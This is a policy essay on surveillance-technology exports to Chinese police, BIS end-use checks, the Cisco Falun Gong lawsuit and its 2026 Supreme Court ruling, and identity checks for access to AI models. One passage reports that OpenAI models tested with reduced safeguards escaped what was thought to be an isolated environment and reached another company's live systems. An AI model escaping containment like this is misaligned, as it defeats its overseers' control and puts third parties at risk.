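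The company would also have to review its own sales material. EFF chose this step with Cisco in mind, because some of the most troubling evidence in the lawsuit against Cisco came from its employees' presentations about the "Falun Gong Evil Religion". In such a case a company could find the evidence in its own slides, without investigating the police.

EFF hoped companies would adopt the scheme voluntarily and expected lawmakers would have to step in if they didn't. When the State Department drafted guidance for exporters of surveillance technology, EFF (2019) called it an excellent template and urged officials to promote it. But guidance is not binding, so supporters of a legal duty can fairly say that EFF's scheme was never properly tried.

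Egan and Heim's main evidence that an enforced duty can change behaviour comes from banking. They recount that American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, but customers also became more evasive.

The law left out ordinary goods for a reason, which is a difficulty for this view. Kevin Wolf, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told AP that mass surveillance can rely on everyday cameras and software whose uses are almost all harmless. Eric Hirschhorn, whom President Obama appointed to lead the office that administers those controls, asked whether America should stop selling computers to China because one in 10,000 might hold data about a dissident. Officials who control goods have to decide before shipment, when they can't tell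 by looking at a computer whether it will be used for payroll or to store data about a dissident.

The provider of a hosted model can put off part of that decision until it has seen how the customer behaves. Egan and Heim would apply this idea to companies that rent out computing power. For the most capable models, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recommends hosted access or formal access agreements, with identity checks, records of use and the power to withdraw access. A person or organisation would then be accountable for every use.

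In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) develop the idea for AI tools that design proteins. A university or similar institution would vouch for its researchers and take responsibility for vetting them. The provider would compare the tool's outputs with known biological sequences and check their likely functions. It would also look for behaviour that does not fit a user's declared research, as a bank looks for payments that do not fit a customer's stated business. They think institutions could start now, without a new law. The pessimists would object that this again leaves the checking to people with a reason to approve users, since a university gains little by refusing to vouch for its own staff.

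The government has begun to try part of this for rented computing. A rule that BIS issued in November 2026 can require a licence for the advanced chips in a data centre if the centre provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The literature on surveillance supports this view less for AI than it may seem to. EFF wrote in 2011 that customer checks were reasonable in the "limited context" of selling sophisticated technology to countries at risk of repression, unlike in some other settings where they are used. A later version of the scheme covers AI built for surveillance, but EFF would exclude general-purpose technology unless the company has a clear reason to expect surveillance. The scheme would therefore not cover most users of a general AI model. Someone can support EFF's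 rules for selling face recognition to the police and still oppose identity checks for all chatbot users.

### Identity is the wrong thing to control

The critics of identity checks start from the harm itself:

1. The danger lies in what a model can do and in what somebody does with it.
2. Nationality and ownership are poor guides to who will misuse a model.
3. Vetting costs lawful users time, privacy and sometimes access.
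4. A safeguard in the model applies to everyone, including people who lied about who they are.

So providers and governments should put their effort into what a model will do for anyone.

Gilad Abiri and Dimitry Kochenov state this most clearly in Verfassungsblog's *Banned From the Future* (2026), a response to the Commerce Department's June 2026 order that Anthropic keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. They point out that a malicious American can misuse a tool for finding software flaws as easily as a foreigner can. The order also shut out French safety researchers at Anthropic itself, who posed no threat. Abiri and Kochenov accept that the models are dangerous, but call citizenship "a spectacularly bad instrument" for managing the danger.

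Some dangers involve no customer, so vetting customers cannot prevent them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, discuss an example from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards. The models got out of what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski think that much of the near-term risk comes from how people deploy and contain models, and that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release.

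Two other policy sources support the case. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that the United States cannot stop powerful AI from spreading through export controls and should regulate it at home. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, names exclusion as one consequence of treating access as a security matter.

The burden on lawful users is easy to underrate because it is spread across many people who each lose a little. When BIS proposed wider controls on police and intelligence customers in 2024, the US Chamber of Commerce predicted that companies would lose buyers who posed no security or human rights concern. Exporters could say that about any rule, but the small internet provider in Errata Security's example would have lost its protection. Privacy also limits what providers can check. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some cloud services make it technically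 impossible for the company to see a customer's data. To check properly, the company would have to remove a protection that honest customers pay for.

The Golden Shield gives this view little support. Anyone who saw "Xinjiang police" on an order form in 2017 could infer a great deal about how the buyer would use the software, whereas a passport is little help in predicting whether its holder will attack a hospital's computers. Identity seems to be a much better guide when the customer is an organisation with a known job than when it is one of millions of individuals. A model's own safeguards would also have trouble with a buyer like the Xinjiang police, since a request to merge two lists of residents looks the same from a police force as from a housing office.

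A further objection is that some abilities are both useful and dangerous. A model that refuses to find software flaws for anyone will also refuse a hospital's security team. A developer that cannot give different users different access faces what *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls an all-or-nothing choice. The paper proposes training a model so that abilities in fields such as virology and cybersecurity sit in separate parts, which the developer can switch on for authorised users. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends giving defenders better access than attackers through identity checks, controls on the model and monitoring. Under both proposals, somebody must decide who counts as authorised.

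Feldman and colleagues go further, arguing that judging requests by their content cannot work in biology. Nobody can yet reliably predict what a newly designed protein will do, so a filter may pass a dangerous one that resembles nothing on record. If the provider can't tell from the output whether a protein is dangerous, it has to consider who is asking.

Abiri and Kochenov already allow for some of this, recommending "vetted access for genuinely dangerous uses" alongside stronger safeguards and monitoring. So they object to sorting people by nationality but accept some identity checks. Feldman and colleagues could probably agree with them on vetting a virologist who wants help with dangerous viruses. The two groups would be more likely to disagree about how many other users a provider should vet, and whether a foreign passport or foreign ownership should count against a user.

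### Five questions that divide the views

1. Did the law forbid the sales to Chinese police, and did anyone check how the police used the goods? If officials prohibited the sales, checked them and still failed to stop them, the pessimists have a strong precedent. If the sales were mostly legal and nobody looked, the record is evidence about weak law and can't tell us much about checks.

2. What does a supplier lose if it ignores what it knows? A duty changes behaviour only if breaking it costs more than the lost sale. EFF wanted companies to face liability for knowingly helping governments commit abuses. Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, argues that the June 2026 ruling has largely closed that route in federal courts, though claims in state and foreign courts remain possible. Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, had joined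 a brief on the side of the people suing Cisco.

3. Can a government regulate remote use of a model as an export? Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds it far from clear that current rules reach it and wants Congress to write a proper framework. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that lawmakers designed export controls for separate transfers of identifiable items, whereas a hosted model is a continuous service. If existing law doesn't fit, supporters of a duty on providers need a new one, and they would have to get it past the lobbying that defeated earlier bills.

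4. Can a provider find out who is using its model? Customer checks are worth little if a banned company can get in through a subsidiary, a reseller or a set of false accounts. Better identification would answer the pessimists' point about hidden users, but it would not move someone who thinks identity predicts misuse badly in the first place.

5. Can a provider recognise misuse and stop it? Supporters of a duty on providers need the answer to be yes, because their main claim for hosted models is that the provider can watch. People who would rely on safeguards for everyone need it even more, since they would have less information about the user to fall back on. Both are in trouble if harmful requests look harmless one at a time, or if a user whom one provider refuses can download a model that will do the same work.

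## Did export law forbid the sales, and did anyone check their use?

For 30 years after the Tiananmen killings, American law barred companies from selling batons to Chinese police but let them sell the police most kinds of servers, routers and databases. In October 2019, the Commerce Department restricted sales of almost everything to police in Xinjiang. From June 2020, the military end-user rule restricted sales of some products to police elsewhere in China. Most of the documented sales to the Golden Shield came before either change.

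### The controls that followed Tiananmen

After Chinese troops killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, while crushing the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, Congress put sanctions into the foreign relations law for fiscal years 1990 and 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the law required the President to suspend licences for exporting crime-control equipment to China and continued an existing suspension of arms export licences. To lift the crime-control suspension, the President must tell Congress either that China has made progress on political reform or that lifting it is in the national interest.

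The law affects only products that need a licence as crime-control equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Crime control and detection* (section 742.7 of the EAR) lists those products, mainly police gear and forensic equipment, by their control-list codes. AP found that the controls largely stopped American companies from exporting restraints, helmets, shields and batons to Chinese buyers. The list includes one code for computers, 4A003, but "for fingerprint computers only".

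The list sorts products by what their makers designed them to do, so a general-purpose server fell outside it even if the buyer was a police force. In 2006, when Congress considered a bill to curb American involvement in Chinese surveillance, technology companies argued that the computers, servers and routers they sold in China were the same as those they sold everywhere else. They were probably right, which is why a list of police equipment could not cover those products. AP reports that regulators warned sex shops not to ship novelty gold handcuffs to China but let Silicon Valley companies sell servers to the Chinese police.

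The old controls came closest to covering the Golden Shield in their explicit restriction on fingerprint recognition systems, but AP found that American companies could still sell equipment to process, store and compare fingerprints. An ordinary database becomes a fingerprint system once it has the right software and the prints, so a company could supply most of a system without selling the restricted part. This may be what IBM meant when it denied selling any "fingerprinting-specific product or technology" in violation of US law.

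Under section 742.7, officials generally look favourably on a licence application unless there is civil disorder in the destination or a risk that the buyer will use the product to abuse human rights. In October 2020 BIS extended this human rights test to nearly all products that need a licence for some other reason, such as national security. This gave officials a reason to refuse a licence to sell an advanced computer to a police force. But they can apply the test only when a company applies for a licence, so they still didn't review sales of ordinary computers, which didn't need one.

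### What five administrations did

AP concluded that five administrations, Republican and Democratic, repeatedly allowed American firms to sell technology to Chinese police and surveillance companies, and sometimes helped the firms do so. Besides its introductions and $35 webinar, the Commercial Service invited American security companies in 2004 to show their products at a Chinese security exposition. In 2010 it advertised an opportunity to sell China's central government a city-wide system of "security, surveillance, and alarm systems". Also in 2010, the US ambassador, Jon Huntsman, led a trade mission to Xinjiang, where the authorities had arrested thousands of Uyghurs after the 2009 riots. A 2015 State Department draft proposed joint US-Chinese research on "urban security" with companies such as IBM.

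Jeanette Chu, an official who worked at the embassy in Beijing and helped give the 2007 webinar, told AP that she used to ask herself about the "scary potential" of each item. No rule gave her grounds to refuse an item because of that potential.

Congress and the Commerce Department both tried to write one:

- Lawmakers introduced bills in 2006, 2007, 2009, 2011 and 2013 to extend the Tiananmen controls to newer policing technology. All of them failed.
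- In 2008 the Commerce Department asked for comments on controlling biometric devices and "integrated security systems", but the administration's term ended before it could act.
- In 2014 and 2015 the department tried to tighten controls on surveillance products, and most of the changes fell through.
- In early 2016 Kevin Wolf, who then ran export controls there, began drafting a rule on surveillance equipment. Colleagues told him it was too complicated.

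Some politicians in both parties partly blame lobbying. AP found that technology and telecoms companies and their trade associations spent hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades on lobbyists whose filings listed important bills on trade with China. The filings also listed other issues, such as tax and privacy, and an unknown share of the money went to those. The total is a good measure of how powerful the opposition was, but it doesn't reliably show how hard the opposition fought any particular bill.

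Lobbying is only part of the explanation. Wolf's draft failed inside the government because it was hard to separate surveillance tools from everyday cameras and software. The two causes are related, since companies can more easily defeat a rule when its drafters can't say exactly what it should cover.

### The Xinjiang listings

BIS got round the problem in October 2019 by naming buyers, adding 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List for their part in repression in Xinjiang. Twenty were the region's Public Security Bureau and bodies under it, and the other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the AI firms SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii and Yitu. Exporters now needed a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, even an office computer, and for most products BIS would presume refusal.

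The listings came about three years after the mass detentions began, and they covered the police of only one region, not those in Tibet or Shanghai. The military end-user rule later extended to police in the rest of the country, but only for the products on its own list. The Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) pointed out that for Russia this rule covers every product subject to the EAR, while for China it leaves out EAR99 goods and much of the control list.

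Listed companies also found ways to keep buying. SenseTime told investors that the listing had had no "material adverse impact" on its business, and its lawyer concluded that the restrictions applied only to the group's Beijing company. SenseTime was raising money and had a reason to play down bad news, but the lawyer's reading fits how BIS then wrote its listings, which usually named one company at a time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that SenseTime and iFlytek reportedly rented advanced chips through cloud providers and bought others through subsidiaries. BIS closed the subsidiary gap in September 2025 by extending listings to majority-owned affiliates, but suspended the change for a year that November.

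Exporters can still get licences to sell to companies on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 of them. Most were for the telecoms company Huawei and the chip maker SMIC, so the total is weak evidence about licensing for police or camera makers. The Trump administration, which wrote the report partly to criticise its predecessor, says it granted 16 licences for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025.

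Cloud services are another gap in export law, because a company can rent computing power without receiving any goods. AP found that Hikvision and Dahua use Amazon Web Services to offer networked surveillance outside China. Hikvision said on its website that one of its video platforms could also run on Microsoft Azure, though Microsoft denied providing services to Hikvision. In procurement documents, a Chinese government-backed institute that works on encryption asked for $280,000 worth of OpenAI services through Azure. OpenAI said that it does not support access from China. The request doesn't show that the institute got the services, but nothing in the law on exporting goods clearly prevented it from doing so. All four attempts in Congress to close this loophole in the year to September 2025 failed.

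### The stalled rule on foreign security services

In July 2024 BIS proposed the closest thing yet to a general rule on police buyers. It would have controlled face-recognition systems as crime-control equipment. It would also have required a licence to send anything on the Commerce Control List to "foreign-security end users", including police at every level, in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule would have covered ordinary 4A994 servers sent to a provincial police bureau, but not EAR99 goods.

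In 2018 Congress banned Americans from supporting foreign military intelligence agencies, but left them free to help civilian ones. In 2019 Reuters revealed that the United Arab Emirates had hired more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives to hack dissidents, journalists and Americans. Congress passed a measure to strengthen the controls in 2022, and BIS tried to put it into effect with its 2024 proposals.

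The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never finalized the proposal, which stalled after the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected. BIS's annual report, which runs to September 2025, lists no final version among its new rules. The six members of Congress who wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August 2026 complained that the rules under the 2022 measure were still unfinished, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026).

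### How many checks the government made

Even with perfect rules, someone would have had to find out where the goods went. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted the post-shipment checks that BIS approved for goods sent to China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Checks approved | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Exports per check |
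|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1,565,597 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2,067,020 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2,023,405 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1,907,162 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1,786,369 | about 10,300 |

These ratios make the checking look even thinner than it was, because they count all exports, most of which were of no interest to BIS. Comparing checks with licences is fairer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that officers in China made an average of 55 checks a year between 2016 and 2021, when about 4,000 licences were active there. That is roughly one check a year for every 73 active licences. But most sales of ordinary servers needed no licence, so this figure excludes them.

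The number of end-use checks worldwide has risen. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to an amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026), and BIS reports 1,840 in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 of those 1,840 checks took place before shipment, when an official can still stop the goods from leaving.

BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad to do this work in 2025, and wanted 30. BIS credits such officers with 88 percent of its checks. If those 11 made all of them, each averaged nearly 150 in the year, or about three a week, often across several countries. A lack of money was not always the obstacle. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. BIS spent much of the later increase on controls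 against Russia and on a new office for the security of technology supply chains. It had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

### China's limits on visits

American officials need the Chinese government's permission to visit a Chinese data centre, under a classified agreement that the two governments reached in 2004. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says the agreement allows one full-time American officer to make checks inside China, although its report elsewhere refers to two. The United States must request a visit within 180 days of shipment, compared with up to five years in most other countries. Visits have sometimes taken place more than 100 days after the request, which would have given a buyer plenty of time to move a rack of servers.

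The committee quotes Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department export control official, who argues that the agreement gives the United States "no effective means to confirm actual end-use or end-users in China". Both he and the committee want tighter controls, but the limits they describe would be a problem for any inspector.

Matthew Axelrod, a BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that Beijing had allowed no end-use visits to mainland China for more than two years before October 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The inspector general counted 230 checks for fiscal years 2020 to 2022, but that figure includes Hong Kong and counts checks that BIS approved, whether or not an officer made them promptly. This probably explains most of the difference.

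In October 2022 BIS set deadlines for end-use checks. If a government's delay prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would start moving the buyer to the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List. Kurland (2024) testified to the Senate for BIS that the bureau put 31 parties in China on the Unverified List in 2023 for failing to schedule checks on time. BIS completed more than 90 checks in China after the change, and approved checks for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 the next year.

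China also ended its strict COVID restrictions in December 2022, which would have made visits easier under any policy. Still, the threat probably helped, because Chinese companies now stood to lose American supplies if officials in Beijing delayed the visits. In 2026 BIS's head of enforcement, David Peters, told lawmakers that he had "not yet seen evidence" of China blocking requests for long periods, according to New Kerala (2026).

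### What happened after the visits

BIS failed to finish some of the checks it had managed to arrange. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 99 of the 642 checks for China and Hong Kong were still open months or years later. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, which covered $1.75 million in goods. Officers had carried out most of the other 76, but specialists had not sent the results to a supervisor for a final rating. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

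The delays let suspect buyers continue as before. Specialists did not put the Chinese parties on the watch list after 13 checks with bad results, or open an investigative lead after five. BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, because their computer system could not alert them to overdue checks. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but rejected their conclusion that it had not done enough to enforce the controls, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement.

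The Commerce Department inspector general's audit of Russia-related checks found lapses similar to those in the China checks. One specialist searched the previous 12 months of shipments for suspicious ones, while another searched the previous five years. Most of the people the auditors interviewed did not know about or use the guidelines for choosing checks. BIS took as long as 706 days to add a party to the watch list after an unverified check. The inspector general had reported several of these weaknesses in 2020, and BIS had responded with guides on how to enter data.

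About 6 percent of those Russia-related checks ended unfavourably, and another 14 percent ended unverified. The China audit gives no such breakdown. Specialists try to choose risky shipments to check, so these shares don't measure how much of all trade is diverted. The auditors concluded that BIS could not really measure how much its checks improved compliance. By August 2025, before the auditors published this conclusion, Congress had required BIS to report to it every year on end-use checks (Akin, *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress*, 2025).

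BIS also checked mainly for risks other than human rights abuses. The overdue checks in China concerned national security, weapons of mass destruction, military users and existing investigations. Kurland did mention human rights abuses among the reasons for monitoring exports to China, but neither of the inspector general's 2026 audits describes a visit to a police data centre.

### Arms exports and European surveillance exports

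The State Department checks American arms exports through a separate programme called Blue Lantern. Its staff investigate buyers before a licence is issued, between the licence and the shipment, or after delivery. Just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 had unfavourable findings, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

That is well above the share of bad results in the Russia-related checks, even after adding the unverified ones to the unfavourable ones. The difference doesn't show that arms buyers cheat more, because Blue Lantern also picks out suspicious cases and can count a buyer's refusal to cooperate as unfavourable, where BIS would record the check as unverified. Blue Lantern's clear advantage is that nearly every arms export needs a licence naming the buyer and the purpose, which investigators can compare with what they find. For an unlicensed server, there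 may be only an invoice. Blue Lantern's results can't be used to judge whether such checks would work in China, since the United States has suspended arms licences for the country since Tiananmen.

In 2021 the European Union tried to write the kind of rule that Wolf could not. Its regulation on dual-use exports lets national authorities require a licence for a cyber-surveillance product that is on no control list, if they tell the exporter that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights abuses. An exporter whose due diligence shows that the buyer intends such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Under American law, by contrast, what the seller knew had no legal consequence for most sales to Chinese police.

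But the European rule covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information and telecoms systems. That includes phone-hacking tools but not general-purpose servers, hard drives or ordinary databases, however much the seller knows about the buyer. The rule would therefore not have covered most of what American companies sold for the Golden Shield. Where it does apply, governments make the final decision and can approve the sale, so the European exports that Human Rights Watch criticised are weak evidence against customer checks themselves.

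### Which sales a rule could have stopped

Most of the documented sales before October 2019 probably needed no export licence. When IBM, Oracle and Esri sold mapping software to China's police in 2009, the police were not on the Entity List, the military end-user rule did not yet cover them, and general-purpose software was not classed as crime-control equipment. Some products may have needed a licence for other reasons, such as strong encryption or computing power. But even an exporter that had thoroughly investigated its police customer and recorded its findings could have shipped most of these goods without asking BIS.

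People sometimes still call such sales enforcement failures. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that BIS "twice failed to prevent" the use of Thermo Fisher's DNA equipment in Xinjiang, but it does not identify a rule that the sales broke. If the sales broke no rule, better inspectors would not have stopped them.

In a few cases, it looks more as if a rule applied and nobody enforced it. Kang found that Dell and VMware sold to police in Xinjiang as late as 2022, when any export to a listed police body there needed a licence. The sales could still have been legal if the companies had licences, the buyers were not on the list, or the products contained too little American technology to come under the EAR. BIS could settle the question from shipping records and contracts, which outsiders do not have. The same uncertainty applies to the fingerprint systems in earlier years.

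The listings worked fairly well against the companies they named but did little to stop sales to others. They ended, for example, Nvidia's and Intel's partnerships with China's three largest surveillance companies. The rule was easy to follow because a compliance officer could look up the customer's name. But Nvidia kept working with unlisted surveillance companies, and Intel worked with the fingerprinting firm Hisign until 2024.

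AP found that sales of surveillance equipment continued after the sanctions of 2019 and 2020, "albeit at a slower pace". It gave no figures, and several things could have slowed the sales. The sanctions closed off some large customers, publicity about the detentions made working with the police embarrassing, and Chinese companies were replacing American products with their own. The Commerce Department's yearly reports for American industry stopped mentioning work with Chinese police, which suggests that companies and officials had become warier of it, though they may also have become less open about it.

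Sales through third parties make the slowdown harder to measure. AP found that contracts to maintain IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products were still everywhere in Chinese policing, and that other companies often did the work. A Chinese contractor can buy spare parts from a distributor in Shanghai and fit them in a police server, leaving the American manufacturer with a record only of its sale to the distributor.

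## What happens to a supplier that ignores what it knows

American law had two main ways to hold a supplier responsible for ignoring what it knew about a customer. The government could punish the supplier for breaking export rules, and people harmed by the customer could sue. Most of the documented sales to Chinese police before October 2019 probably broke no export rule, so a lawsuit was often the only legal threat.

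In the most important lawsuit, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued Cisco, a Californian maker of network equipment. The case began in 2011 and reached the Supreme Court in 2026 without a trial.

### The leaked Cisco presentation

In 2002 a Cisco employee wrote a 90-page presentation about the aims of China's police, and in 2008 it leaked. Cisco confirmed it was authentic, according to the Benton Institute's *Cisco File Raises Censorship Concerns*. One slide listed "combating Falun Gong evil cult and other hostile elements" as a police goal. The next slide began with the words "Cisco Opportunity", according to eWeek's *Cisco Denies China Censorship Complicity*.

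A Senate subcommittee questioned Cisco's general counsel, Mark Chandler, in May 2008. In written testimony, Chandler (2008) said that Cisco sold the same equipment worldwide and did not customise it to help governments block information. A network manager can use the same feature to block a site that spreads viruses or one that criticises the government, and Chandler argued that no maker could remove it without exposing networks to attack. He also said that Cisco obeyed US export rules, including the law Congress passed after Tiananmen.

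According to Nextgov's *Cisco grilled for allegedly helping Chinese surveillance* (2008), Chandler told the hearing that a low-level employee had written the slides and that they described China's goals, not Cisco's views. He said Cisco had sold the police only routers and switches, with basic training and support. Shiyu Zhou, who ran a group of anti-censorship services, gave the senators a second document, in Chinese, by the same employee. Zhou called it a sales pitch that explained to police how to use Cisco equipment to restrict people's use of the web.

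The slides are good evidence that somebody at Cisco knew what the police wanted and saw a chance to sell to them, but they don't show what Cisco then built. Chandler's written denial is also incomplete, because it mostly concerned equipment for blocking websites, whereas police used the Golden Shield's databases to find people.

### What the Falun Gong members alleged

The plaintiffs sued Cisco and several of its executives in a federal court in California on 19 May 2011. According to the Taipei Times (2011), they relied on internal sales material, including a slide stating that one goal of the Golden Shield was to "douzheng" Falun Gong. *Douzheng*, which the plaintiffs translate as "violent struggle", is a Communist Party term for a campaign against its enemies.

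*Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sets out the allegations. The plaintiffs said that Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, met China's president, Jiang Zemin, repeatedly from 1998 to discuss the Golden Shield. Cisco also allegedly handed out brochures at Beijing trade shows that presented its services as useful for the *douzheng* of Falun Gong. In 2001 the police chose Cisco to submit a high-level design for a national network, and it later won several contracts.

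The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco then did the following:

- It built a library of "signatures", meaning patterns of internet activity typical of Falun Gong, so that police could identify individual believers. It added these signatures to its regular software upgrades.
- It connected its security software to databases on Falun Gong believers. The resulting system held their contacts, family details and records of past interrogations.
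- It supplied a tool that it marketed as able to recognise Falun Gong emails, which often contained pictures.
- It trained police and agents of Office 610, the Party body that the plaintiffs said existed to persecute Falun Gong.

According to the plaintiffs, police used the system to identify all 14 of them, or the relatives they represented, before detaining and abusing them. Scheffer quotes a brief in which they said officers torturing one man brought up his emails and a website he had created anonymously.

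If the claims about design are true, Cisco's defence that it sold everyone the same equipment fails. An ordinary router can be used to block any address, but a library of Falun Gong signatures has hardly any use except to find Falun Gong members. Engineers who built one would have known whom the police were looking for. Cisco said in 2011 that there was "no basis" for the allegations and that it did not customise products in ways that would facilitate repression.

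The plaintiffs' evidence was uneven. They had slides and brochures to support their claims about marketing. But their claim that Chambers and Jiang discussed *douzheng* relied on at least one expert's account, according to *Doe I et al v. Cisco Systems, Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2014).

### Fifteen years without a trial

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over wrongs that violate international law. The trial court put the case on hold in 2011 while the Supreme Court decided whether the statute covers conduct abroad, then dismissed the case in September 2014. Judge Edward Davila accepted that the plaintiffs had "properly pled" that Cisco customised and marketed the Golden Shield for Chinese police, but found the connection between Cisco's acts in California and the abuses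 in China too weak.

The Ninth Circuit revived the case against Cisco in July 2023. It held that a company is liable for aiding and abetting if it knowingly gave help that had a substantial effect on the abuse. Appeals courts already disagreed about whether knowledge is enough or the company must also have wanted the abuse to happen, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed*. The difference matters a great deal for suppliers, because a company that sells to police who torture people usually does it for the money, without wanting anyone tortured.

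Judge Morgan Christen disagreed with the other two judges about the Alien Tort Statute. To find Cisco liable, a court would first have to find that the Communist Party and the police ministry had violated international law, and Christen thought such a finding could damage relations with China.

In January 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Cisco's appeal in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026). Cisco had also asked it to decide whether knowledge is enough for liability, but the justices left that question out of their order accepting the case.

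### The Supreme Court's ruling

The U.S. Supreme Court ended these claims on 23 June in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). The ruling depends on the difference between a court's power to hear a kind of case and a person's legal right to sue, called a cause of action. The Alien Tort Statute gives courts that power but does not itself create a right to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Court had said that judges could occasionally create such rights for violations of well-established international norms.

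The Court has now held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create any new rights to sue under this statute. It left alone its earlier assumption that people can sue over three offences that the lawyer William Blackstone listed in the 18th century: piracy, violating the rights of ambassadors and violating a promise of safe passage. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned for the majority that since judges can't create a right to sue over torture, they can't create one against those who help torturers either.

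Barrett argued that these cases nearly always require American judges to examine the acts of foreign governments, while foreign policy belongs to Congress and the President. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to define offences against international law. Since 2004 the Supreme Court had come to hold that one good reason to leave a matter to Congress is enough to stop judges from creating a right to sue, and Barrett thought the risk to foreign relations was always such a reason. The Court itself had never created such a right under the statute, so Barrett doubted that anyone was relying on it to do so.

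One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets a victim sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. The Court held that the law does not cover people who only aid and abet torture, because Congress mentions aiding and abetting explicitly when it wants to include it. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented on the Alien Tort Statute, agreed with this result, so the vote on the torture law was eight to one.

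Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting on both laws, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She could not see why judges may recognise a right to sue over piracy but not over torture or genocide. She thought judges could consider diplomatic risks case by case. In this case, Congress and several administrations had already condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, Cisco was an American company, and China had not objected to the suit, though it had objected to an earlier one. On the torture law, she argued that a company that equips a torture chamber does "subject" people to torture.

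Sotomayor's points about China make a diplomatic crisis over this case seem unlikely. But the US government, which would have had to deal with one, sided with Cisco.

### What the Court did not decide

The Court did not decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged. Cisco had asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial, and at that stage judges assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. Sotomayor's account of Cisco's conduct therefore comes from the complaint and is not a court's finding. Sherman reports that when Sotomayor said at the April hearing that Cisco knew people would be tortured, the company's lawyer replied that it "vigorously disputes those allegations".

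The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports the ruling, says that Cisco's sales of networking equipment to the police were legal under Commerce Department rules. That may be true, but it would not have settled the lawsuit, because a company can comply with export rules and still knowingly help its customer torture people. The Court did not decide whether knowledge would have been enough to make Cisco liable, and the question now hardly matters under these two laws.

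### How much the threat of lawsuits mattered

According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), the ruling ends most Alien Tort Statute claims against companies, because almost all of them have been for aiding and abetting. Three weeks later, the defence contractor CACI, which Iraqis had sued over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, was already relying on the ruling in an appeal (CACI, 2026).

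Supporters and critics of the ruling mostly agree that companies now have less to fear from lawsuits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cisco Slams The Door on ATS, and Perhaps All Other, Implied Causes* (2026) welcomes the ruling because businesses no longer have to choose between expensive settlements and the risk of a devastating lawsuit. Scheffer fears that some companies will now have an incentive to profit from abuses abroad. He quotes the Yale law professor Harold Hongju Koh, who worried that the United States could become "a safe harbor for digital abusers".

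The threat may not have been very strong before the ruling. Sotomayor cites a study that counted 300 suits under the statute up to 2022, of which 52 succeeded. But some companies paid millions of dollars to settle. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) predicts that such settlements will become smaller or rarer.

The case against Cisco was pending from 2011, yet Seagate still advertised hard drives for Chinese police in 2022, and Western Digital was at a police trade expo in 2024. The threat of a lawsuit evidently didn't deter those two companies. It may have deterred others, but nobody can count the sales that cautious lawyers stopped.

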